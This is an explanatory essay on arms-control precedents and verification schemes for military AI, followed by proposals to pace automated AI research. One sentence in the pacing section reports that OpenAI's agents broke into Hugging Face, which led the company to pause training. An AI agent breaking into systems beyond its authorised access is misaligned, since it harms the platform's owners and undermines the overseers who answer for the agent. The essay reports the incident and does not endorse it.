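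Complaints went through naval attachés, and delegations met every year to review them. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, describes how the US Navy quietly documented unsafe manoeuvres and kept the meetings away from the press. An American diplomat who attended two of the meetings in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a Soviet pilot had broken the agreement, something the admiral probably would not have said in public.

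Pedrozo writes that for forty years the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe ship handling and aerobatics when the two forces operated close together, though this is an expert's judgement rather than a count of incidents. Relations were also improving in 1972, which might have calmed the navies without the agreement. But the annual meetings continued through the tense years of the early 1980s, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows they were still taking place in May 2021.

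The agreement worked without inspectors because the victim of a violation was there and saw it within seconds. A dangerous pass gave the offender no lasting advantage, and the other navy could photograph it, complain, or make a similar pass a week later. Both navies also risked losing sailors in a collision.

According to an encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the Americans insisted that the agreement leave out encounters between submarines, which depend on staying hidden. The agreement also didn't apply in territorial waters, where Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in 1988.

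Rules for visible conduct are not enough to prevent incidents if one side wants a confrontation. The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet CNAS notes that incidents continued. Pedrozo's article, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, opposes copying the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement for China, partly because the rules would not apply to the Chinese law-enforcement ships and fishing trawlers that confront American vessels.

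### Rules of the road for machines

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", especially for ships and aircraft. It could set rules for how autonomous craft behave near a rival's forces, require notice before a state sends them into a disputed area, and ban them from some areas. States could also adopt a "shoot-second" posture, under which an autonomous craft fires only if fired on first. Other states can observe whether a boat turned away without inspecting its code.

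Existing rules may not cover autonomous craft. The 2014 US–China rules seem to leave out uncrewed vessels, because they borrow a definition from the law of the sea under which a warship has a crew. A paper discussed at a workshop on rules for autonomous systems made this point. Founders Pledge helped to fund the workshop and describes it in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The paper's successor, a report by Thomas Shugart for CNAS (2024), recommended amending the US–China agreements.

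Shugart also wants the United States and its allies to adopt such rules even if China refuses, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. That makes sense for rules against collisions, because a boat that gives way also protects itself, but a promise not to shoot first is riskier to make alone.

Software also needs more exact rules than people do. A captain can judge what "well clear" means, but a programmer has to choose a number, and two navies may choose different ones. The 1972 negotiators discussed fixed distances but settled for general rules of conduct, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article.

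A boat could signal that it is autonomous with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. But a remotely controlled boat may switch to autonomous operation when it loses its link, so a painted label could be wrong when it matters. The workshop's organisers therefore treated all uncrewed craft alike. A boat could instead broadcast the rules it follows, such as "I will stay 500 metres away" or "I will not fire first". A rival can then compare the boat's behaviour with those rules.

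A government may still prefer to keep its rival guessing. If B knows that A's boats always give way, B can push them out of a disputed area. If B knows that a boat has no crew, B may feel freer to seize it, as a Chinese navy crew did with an American underwater drone in 2016. Ambiguity also lets a government order a provocative approach and then blame the software. CNAS warns, however, that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be more dangerous than no signal.

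### One encounter, with and without the rules

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, has proposed that the United States and China require "affirmative human authorization" for any use of weapons in peacetime and routine encounters, such as when one side's ship shadows the other's. His proposal appears in a response published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

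Suppose that A has an armed, uncrewed boat in a disputed strait, and B sends a similar boat to photograph it. B's boat approaches at 10 metres a second, about 20 knots. A's software treats anything within 200 metres as a possible attack. The table compares what happens with no agreement and with two rules: boats must stay 500 metres apart, and a person must approve any shot. (The figures are illustrative.)

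| Time | Distance | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 1,000 m | B's boat approaches | B's boat approaches |
| 0:50 | 500 m | B's boat keeps coming | B's boat turns away; if it doesn't, A's boat sends a warning and alerts an operator |
| 1:20 | 200 m | A's boat fires | A's operator has had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire |
| 1:21 | 190 m | B's boat fires back | If A fired, B's operator decides whether to fire back |

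With the rules, the encounter normally ends at 0:50. If B's boat has malfunctioned, A's operator has 30 seconds to consider that possibility, or a minute if A's boat moves away at 5 metres a second. Faster boats need a longer stand-off distance. At 20 metres a second, B's boat would cover the 300 metres in 15 seconds, so the stand-off distance would have to be 800 metres to give the operator 30 seconds.

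Both sides can check the distance on radar, but B cannot tell whether a person approved A's shot unless the shot came too soon for anyone to have approved it.

A could lose its boat while waiting for an operator, especially if B jams the link. That loss is easier to accept when nobody is on board. As in the stag hunt, a side that can withstand a betrayal needs less confidence in its rival. The argument doesn't work if A's boat is guarding a crewed ship.

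A state could also abuse a fixed minimum distance. Ten boats stationed a kilometre apart could close a ten-kilometre strait to any craft that had to stay 500 metres from each of them. The agreement would need to ban using the rule to block a passage, and rivals who disagree about who owns the water would probably argue over that clause too.

### Cyberattacks and the loss of a witness

The victim of a cyberattack usually sees the damage before it knows who caused it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai addressed this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Both have taken part in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

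Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Sisson wants the United States and China to give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell the resulting attack from one its rival had ordered.

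Jiang proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two countries to define meaningful human control together, so that they can't use the same term to justify different levels of autonomy.

Sisson's rule would allow an attack on a power grid if a person ordered it. Kahl's response to her earlier article goes further on nuclear systems, suggesting that neither country use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control, even if a person ordered it.

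A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing dangerous military activities is a Cold War precedent for protecting command systems. The treaty text (United Nations, 1990) defines interference with command networks as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the signals and systems used to control forces. Troops who detected such interference from the other side's forces nearby could inform them and ask them to stop. That procedure relied on knowing whom to ask, which is much harder when an attack passes through computers in several countries.

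Much would also depend on what counts as starting an attack. An officer might approve planting a program in an electricity company's network in January, and the program might automatically cut the power in June. A defensive system might trace an intrusion to a server and disable that server without detecting that it also supports a hospital. The system's owner would call this defence. A stricter rule would require a person's approval immediately before each action that could disrupt a protected system.

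The victim still could not check whether anyone had given approval. It might not know what an intruder intended, because a spy and a saboteur can break into a network in the same way. Kahl points out that AI tools suitable for cyberattacks are likely to be on both civilian and military networks, and that opening those networks to a rival could expose them to espionage.

The ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems is the most believable part of these proposals, because breaking it could be disastrous for the attacker. A country that suddenly loses contact with its missiles may think a nuclear strike has begun. A government has less reason to keep software from attacking a power grid, especially in wartime. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

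### When a call comes too late

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. In his scenario, one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. An official could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that the government was still investigating. Chan suggests another use in *AI risks from non-state actors*. If a criminal or terrorist group disguised its attack as a rival state's, the two governments could use the hotline to work out the source before either retaliated.

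Hotlines have helped before. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Soviet forces nearby might otherwise have mistaken these aircraft for the start of an attack.

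Cyber systems can act much faster than aircraft. Suppose each side's software needs two seconds to detect and answer the other's move, and an official needs ten minutes to reach someone with authority in the other capital. The programs could make 300 moves before the two officials began talking. A hotline is too slow to interrupt such an exchange, so any limit on it has to be built into the software beforehand.

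The official on the other side may also choose not to answer. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that US forces had shot down. Baptista and Chen quote Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own. A new AI hotline would have the same problem, and so could the official incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026.

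Even so, a call made long after the machines have finished can prevent the next round of retaliation, provided it comes before people retaliate. The first exchange may be automated, but people would probably decide whether to respond with missiles or a larger cyberattack. Suppose the exchange shuts down A's ports within two minutes, and A's leaders plan to decide on their response in six hours. If B answers within an hour, A has five hours to check B's explanation, but if B takes three days, A will already have acted.

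The governments could shorten the wait by approving a few messages in advance. A Chinese duty officer who can't explain an incident might still be allowed to send a message that means "we did not order this and are investigating". The two sides could practise sending it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings on AI incidents, modelled partly on the 1998 maritime consultations, so that the channels exist before a crisis. Kahl also wants agreed ways to authenticate voices and texts, because an attacker could use AI to fake the call.

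A deliberate attacker could send the same message to buy time. B can make its claim more believable by shutting down the program responsible and giving A the technical details needed to block it. A may not be able to tell who ordered the first attack, but it can see whether the attacks stop.

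## Proposals for proving that a human made the decision

A rival can see a drone fire a missile, but not whether a person chose the target. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way for the drone's owner to prove afterwards that a person did. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons.

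The proposed treaty would ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves but allow remotely controlled ones. Because a software change could turn an allowed weapon into a banned one, inspectors would look for evidence that a person had ordered a particular attack. Altmann still favoured this approach in 2024.

### What the glass boxes record

Under the scheme, the operator's console saves a file covering the moments up to and including the commands to select and attack a target. The file could contain:

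- the video and other data that the operator saw
- a second video showing the operator's hands on the controls
- the commands that the console received
- codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps held on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work

The state would keep this file. A device on the console would store only the time of the attack command and a *cryptographic hash* of the file, a short string of characters that identifies it. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be public.

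Mittelsteadt illustrates hashing with the Book of Genesis. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns its 39,808 words into 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the text, or write another text that has the same hash. A state can therefore use a hash to commit to a file without revealing its contents.

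The file stays secret only if its contents are hard to guess. If it held only the word "tank" or "truck", an inspector could hash both words and see which one matched. Video contains too much random detail to guess this way, and engineers can protect shorter files by adding a long random number before hashing.

Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to check the glass boxes and copy the hashes and times. States would also register every remotely operated weapon, and each weapon could carry its own glass box. When the operator orders an attack, the console's box would send the hash and time to the weapon's box over the weapon's normal communications link. The weapon's box would also record when the weapon fired. Automatic missile defences could be exempt from the ban, but they would still have to keep records.

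Arms controllers had considered similar methods before. In 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin suggested that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). The paper applies the idea to nuclear warheads.

### One attack and one complaint

Suppose that country A's drone destroys a truck belonging to country B. The table shows what the scheme would record. (The example is invented, and the hash is shortened.)

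| Time | What happens | What the scheme keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:30 | The operator starts to examine the truck on live video | A's file includes the video |
| 14:02:50 | The operator selects the truck as a target | A's file includes the command |
| 14:03:05 | The operator orders the attack | The console's box stores the time and the hash, 7c1e… |
| 14:03:06 | The hash reaches the drone | The drone's box stores a copy |
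| 14:03:07 | The drone fires | The drone's box stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data |

Inspectors copy the contents of both boxes on their next visit. B then complains that it was jamming the drone's link at the time, so no operator could have ordered the attack. The organisation may ask A for the file if there is enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. Gubrud (2014) suggested in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the organisation might also check a quota of attacks at random.

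A hands over the file, and the inspectors compute its hash. If they get 7c1e…, A has not changed the file since the console's box stored the hash. The copy on the drone shows that the link was working, and the time stamps show that the order came before the shot. The video shows that the operator examined the truck for 35 seconds, which would satisfy a 30-second minimum review.

If A had cut even one second from the video, the hashes would not match. If A said it had lost the file, the inspectors would still know the file had existed. If the drone's box had recorded a shot but no earlier command, A would have to explain why. The clocks have to be accurate, because only two seconds separate the order from the shot.

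Gubrud and Altmann expected A to reveal only selected details, but a single hash lets inspectors check only the whole file. A could solve this by splitting the file into four parts, hashing each part, and then hashing the list of four hashes. To prove which commands the operator gave, A would hand over the part containing them, along with the hashes of the other three. The inspectors could check that part against the stored hash without seeing the video.

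Inspectors could detect rushed approvals by checking a small random sample of attack files. Suppose one party makes 1,000 attacks, and 50 of the files show an operator approving a target almost instantly. If inspectors choose 60 files at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50.

### What a match cannot prove

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file, but the file could have been false from the start. A state could record an actor pressing buttons while software made the decision. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which concerns civilian AI agents, illustrates this weakness by comparing a logbook with a flight recorder. A crew writes its own logbook, but the manufacturer seals the recorder and independent investigators open it. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, outsiders can inspect the glass box, but the state's own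 cameras and computers produce the file. A secure chip could confirm which software the console was running, but not what was in front of the camera.

A could also attack with a weapon it had never registered. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. This is more convincing for large aircraft than for small drones that a workshop can assemble from commercial parts. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its glass box, so investigators would have to rely on the console's records or whatever they could recover from the wreckage. Kallenborn (2025) has called for using drone forensics in checks after an attack, which could help when the owner refuses to cooperate.

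An operator who approves every target without thinking would still produce a valid file. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to prevent this by requiring the commander to hold fire unless he or she had enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. Inspectors could at least see whether the screen showed a clear picture or just a label. But the file starts shortly before the attack, so it may not show how the target got onto a list. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that a person's presence achieves almost nothing if machines have already taken over the important judgements in intelligence analysis.

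A hidden autonomous mode would leave no trace in the records until A used it. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged a "significant risk" that states would secretly prepare such modes. They thought that their scheme could verify a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people and at military targets of limited importance, but that strategic threats might need stronger measures. If A's first autonomous attack destroyed most of B's air force, B would gain little from proving the violation a month later.

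The scheme also depends on inspectors visiting bases, and the proposal does not explain how they would do this during a war. A could instead send its hashes to the treaty organisation every day. At 32 bytes for each hash and eight for the time, 10,000 attacks would take up only 400 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Inspectors could check the files after the war, but nobody would have checked the glass boxes during it, and A could have left some attacks out.

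B could learn about A's attacks from the times of the entries in a stolen database. If 400 entries were made between two and three in the morning, B would know when A had attacked and on what scale. Gubrud and Altmann underestimated this risk when they wrote that such a database would contain only "strings of gibberish". A could avoid revealing this information by sending one hash a day that covered all its files.

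Gubrud and Altmann called their design a "conceptual sketch", and no one appears to have published a test of a glass box on a weapon. More recent proposals are also at an early stage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure devices attached to AI chips, an idea developed mainly for monitoring data centres, might one day enforce rules inside military drones. It calls this use "still quite speculative", partly because nobody knows whether engineers can turn arms control promises into rules that a chip can check.

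### Checking the weapon instead

Other methods involve examining the weapon or watching its behaviour. They can check its *capability* (what it could do), its *configuration* (how its owner has set it up) or its *use* (what happened in a real attack).

| Method | What it detects | How a cheat could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-box records | Use | Attack with an unregistered weapon |
| Reading the software that releases weapons | Configuration during the visit | Load different software afterwards |
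| Looking for AI chips | Capability | Run a simpler program on an ordinary processor |
| Monitoring the software for changes | Configuration over time | Hide a forbidden change in a routine update |
| Inspecting control stations and links | Capability for human control | Leave the operators out in wartime |
| Observing exercises | Use in that exercise | Switch to another mode in wartime |
| Timing reactions in combat | Use | Program the weapon to wait |

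Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to let inspectors examine only part of a weapon's software. In a drone, they would read the code of the system that releases weapons and trace every route by which a command to fire could reach it. The fuel system and other sensitive parts could stay closed, but inspectors would assume that AI controlled them. The drone would pass if the command to fire could come only from a human operator through parts the inspectors had examined, and fail if a closed part could send it.

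All commands could also go through a *verification checkpoint*, a small program that blocks forbidden instructions. For example, it might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but refuse a command to fire from the same source. Inspectors could understand this program more easily than the drone's full software. Mittelsteadt admits that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way, that the checkpoint might slow them down, and that disclosing any code makes hacking easier.

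Looking for AI chips is less intrusive but less informative. A large drone that must react quickly may need such a chip, while a small one may work with an ordinary processor. A drone may also use an AI chip only for navigation. Mittelsteadt recommends this method as a first check to decide which weapons need closer examination.

After an inspection, the inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the installed code on their next visit. A device on the weapon could broadcast the current hash from time to time. But every legitimate update would change the hash, so inspectors would have to approve each new version. An air force that updated its drones weekly would need almost constant inspections.

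Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run code. A sensor would learn the drone's normal patterns and report unfamiliar ones, without reading any code. In Pentagon-funded research, a similar method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can also change the patterns. If sensors wrongly reported 1 percent of drones each day, a fleet of 1,000 would produce ten daily false alarms.

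Even with complete access to a weapon's software, inspectors might not be able to establish whether a human made the decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems have no method that gives equally conclusive evidence.

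### Judging from the outside

Control stations and communication links are easier to inspect than code. Gubrud notes that if a weapon has neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator, one can reasonably infer that it works autonomously. However, a link does not prove that a human controls the weapon. Inspectors may learn more by counting the stations. If one side has 500 armed drones and stations for only 20 operators, it must plan to fly a few at a time, give each operator many drones, or let the drones act alone.

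Exercises let a rival see the weapons in operation. In a response to Sisson, Colin Kahl suggests that the United States and China notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, then share the safety lessons. They could also invite observers to cut the link between the drones and their operators halfway through an exercise. If the drones then stopped looking for targets, they would be behaving as promised in the mode their owner chose to demonstrate, but they might behave differently in another mode.

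In combat, B could look for shots fired too soon for a human to have approved them. A could evade this check by programming its weapons to wait 40 seconds before firing, but would give up much of their advantage. According to an article in Lawfare, faster reaction is probably the strongest military motive for letting machines attack by themselves. The delayed weapons would still need fewer operators and could keep fighting when B jammed their communications.

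Those remaining advantages can reveal that the weapons are choosing their own targets. If 300 drones attack 300 separate targets in the same minute, B can ask whether A has 300 operators. If A's drones keep attacking newly arrived vehicles while B is jamming their links, A's operators are unlikely to have chosen those targets. B can gather this evidence without A's permission, but only after fighting has begun.

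### Why a state might refuse

Inspections that could catch cheating may also help an enemy plan an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, one state's inspections of another must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two states could always find an acceptable deal.

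Suppose A wants at least a 50 percent chance of catching B in a violation, and B will accept no more than a 5-point rise in A's chance of winning a war. (The figures are illustrative.)

| What B opens to inspection | A's chance of catching a violation | Rise in A's chance of winning a war |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and times | 10 percent | 1 point |
| Files on disputed attacks | 55 percent | 3 points |
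| All of its weapons' software | 90 percent | 20 points |

Opening the files on disputed attacks would satisfy both sides. But if opening them gave A only a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, none of the three options would work, even if B did not intend to cheat.

Iraq resisted inspections in the 1990s although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks were. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see.

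The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that better inspection methods can help. The United States first demanded access to any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. Its negotiators later proposed access to a single production plant. They also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

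Gubrud and Altmann's scheme follows a similar principle, but a file reveals more than that sensor would. The video could show B how clear A's camera images are at a given distance and how A's operators choose targets. B might make false complaints to obtain more files. A neutral organisation could examine the files and report only whether A had complied, but both sides would have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq.

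Kahl adds that AI creates a "double-distinguishability problem". Military AI software may look like civilian software, and a drone or satellite that uses AI may look the same as one that does not. Inspectors would therefore have to look very closely, and they might learn about many other weapons in the process, because armed forces are likely to use related software throughout their operations.

American and Soviet negotiators faced both difficulties in their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other space systems. The two sides never agreed on a ban. Civilian and military nuclear plants also resemble each other, but governments have been more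 willing to admit inspectors to them, because inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

AI is closer to the satellite case, so there is good reason to check how states use weapons rather than what the weapons could do. Better analysis will not necessarily make inspections more acceptable. An article in War on the Rocks warns that AI tools that help inspectors detect violations can also help them infer secrets from the same data.

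Political conditions are also unfavourable for new verification agreements. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

States have a selfish reason to keep trustworthy records, to defend themselves against false accusations. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940, German aircraft flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A verified record could have supported a German claim that the bombing was a mistake, though it might not have persuaded Britain to hold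 back.

A government could start keeping such records before any treaty exists and deposit a daily hash of them with a neutral country. The government would keep the files themselves and could decide after an incident whether to open one. Rivals would suspect it of opening only the files that helped its case, but they would know that it had not written those files after the accusation.

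## Proposals to pace automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use one model to help build the next. If a model could design, train and test its successor, and the successor could do the same, several generations might appear before anyone had properly studied the first. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*. A required wait or review between models would give people time to examine each one before it helped build the next, just as requiring an operator's approval before a drone fires gives a person time to check the decision.

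AI research is already partly automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in a year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty".

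Each company has reason to fear slowing down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions". According to Scientific American, the company cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and said labs would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

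### Three proposals

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually drew 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter sets no limit and commits nobody to slowing down. Its signatories wanted a way to slow down to exist before anyone needed it. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, warned that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

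In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability so that work on safety could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a model with "significantly greater capabilities" before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Companies would also have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the danger to the public was unacceptable.

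On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Rival labs would agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure the limits. This approach is closer to a triggered halt, since a company would stop when a measurement reached an agreed level.

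| Proposal | What it measures | Who decides | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Governments, once they have the tools | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's waiting period | Days since a company finished a much stronger model | A US agency, under a law passed by Congress | Frontier AI companies under US law |
| OpenAI's limits | How well a model predicts text, and other measures | The labs, by agreement | The labs that agree |

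Each proposal leaves important terms open. Amodei doesn't define "significantly", so a company might train five models, each slightly better than the last, and say that none of them triggered the wait. OpenAI's limits would lift when a lab's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a milestone, but a lab that judges its own monitoring has an interest in finding it good enough. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what pacing means in operation. His complaint applies more to the July letter than to Amodei's wait, which includes a number.

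In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Neither document sets a limit on the pace of research, and by early December the labs had exchanged proposals but had not announced a joint limit.

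### What companies have done alone

Anthropic has adopted a short version of Amodei's wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply that model to research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (*Pretraining* is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

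OpenAI has also paused work, though in response to incidents. Axios reported that Altman said the company had paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It paused training and evaluation of its top models again in September, which Altman and Brockman later said came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

None of these steps is an agreement. Anthropic can end its experiment whenever it likes, and no rival promised anything in return. The steps show that a leading company can accept some delay without waiting for the others. This fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, but it may only mean that the delays put the company at little disadvantage.

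The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median results from the group's model of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
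| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He also calls the assumptions behind the 60-to-90-day estimate generous, because they are that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

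Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy "an extra year or two".

### Why a 60-day wait doesn't add 60 days each time

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the best model they may already use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a lab needs 120 days of research at today's speed to produce each new model, and each model doubles the speed of research once the lab can use it. (The figures are illustrative.)

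| | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Day 120 | Day 120 | None |
| Model 2 | Day 180 | Day 210 | 30 days |
| Model 3 | Day 210 | Day 270 | 60 days |
| Model 4 | Day 225 | Day 300 | 75 days |

With the wait, the lab cannot use model 1 for research until day 180. By then it has done half the work on model 2 at the old speed, and it finishes the other half at double speed in 30 days. Model 4 arrives only 75 days late, even though the lab has by then completed 60-day waits after models 1 and 2 and part of a third.

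But the example also supports Amodei, who compares the wait to "a control rod" in a nuclear reactor. Without the wait, the gap between models keeps halving, so every later model would arrive before day 240. With it, the lab has finished only two models by then. Real research could not double in speed forever, since experiments need chips and time. Still, a fixed wait slows research most when research is fastest, which is when people would otherwise have the least time to study each model.

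A delay can affect more than the date superintelligence arrives. Sixty days could be enough for testers to find a serious fault in a model before it writes its successor's code. But if nobody examines the model in that time, the lab will have lost sixty days and gained nothing.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks even the principle is too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude leading to a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. He wants the companies to stop. Lifland also wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown, but he considers the 14-day experiment useful practice.

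### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's proposal depends on finding a number that rivals would accept. Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. Its perplexity is low if it usually assigns a high probability to the fragment that comes next.

Suppose a model gives the next two correct fragments probabilities of one-half and one-quarter. Multiplying the inverse probabilities, 2 and 4, gives 8, and the square root of 8 is about 2.8. The model is therefore as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely fragments each time. For a passage of *n* fragments, researchers multiply all the inverse probabilities and take the *n*th root. They often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the *loss*.

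The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of Pachocki's published figures. OpenAI tests its models on internal code excluded from their training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99. When the loss reached about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

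Perplexity has an advantage over counting the computing power that went into a model, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same computing power, as a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out. Pachocki also gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures, since competitors can use them to see how far OpenAI has got.

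On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it doesn't measure what a model learns in *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's evidence, which compares loss with Anthropic's capability index.

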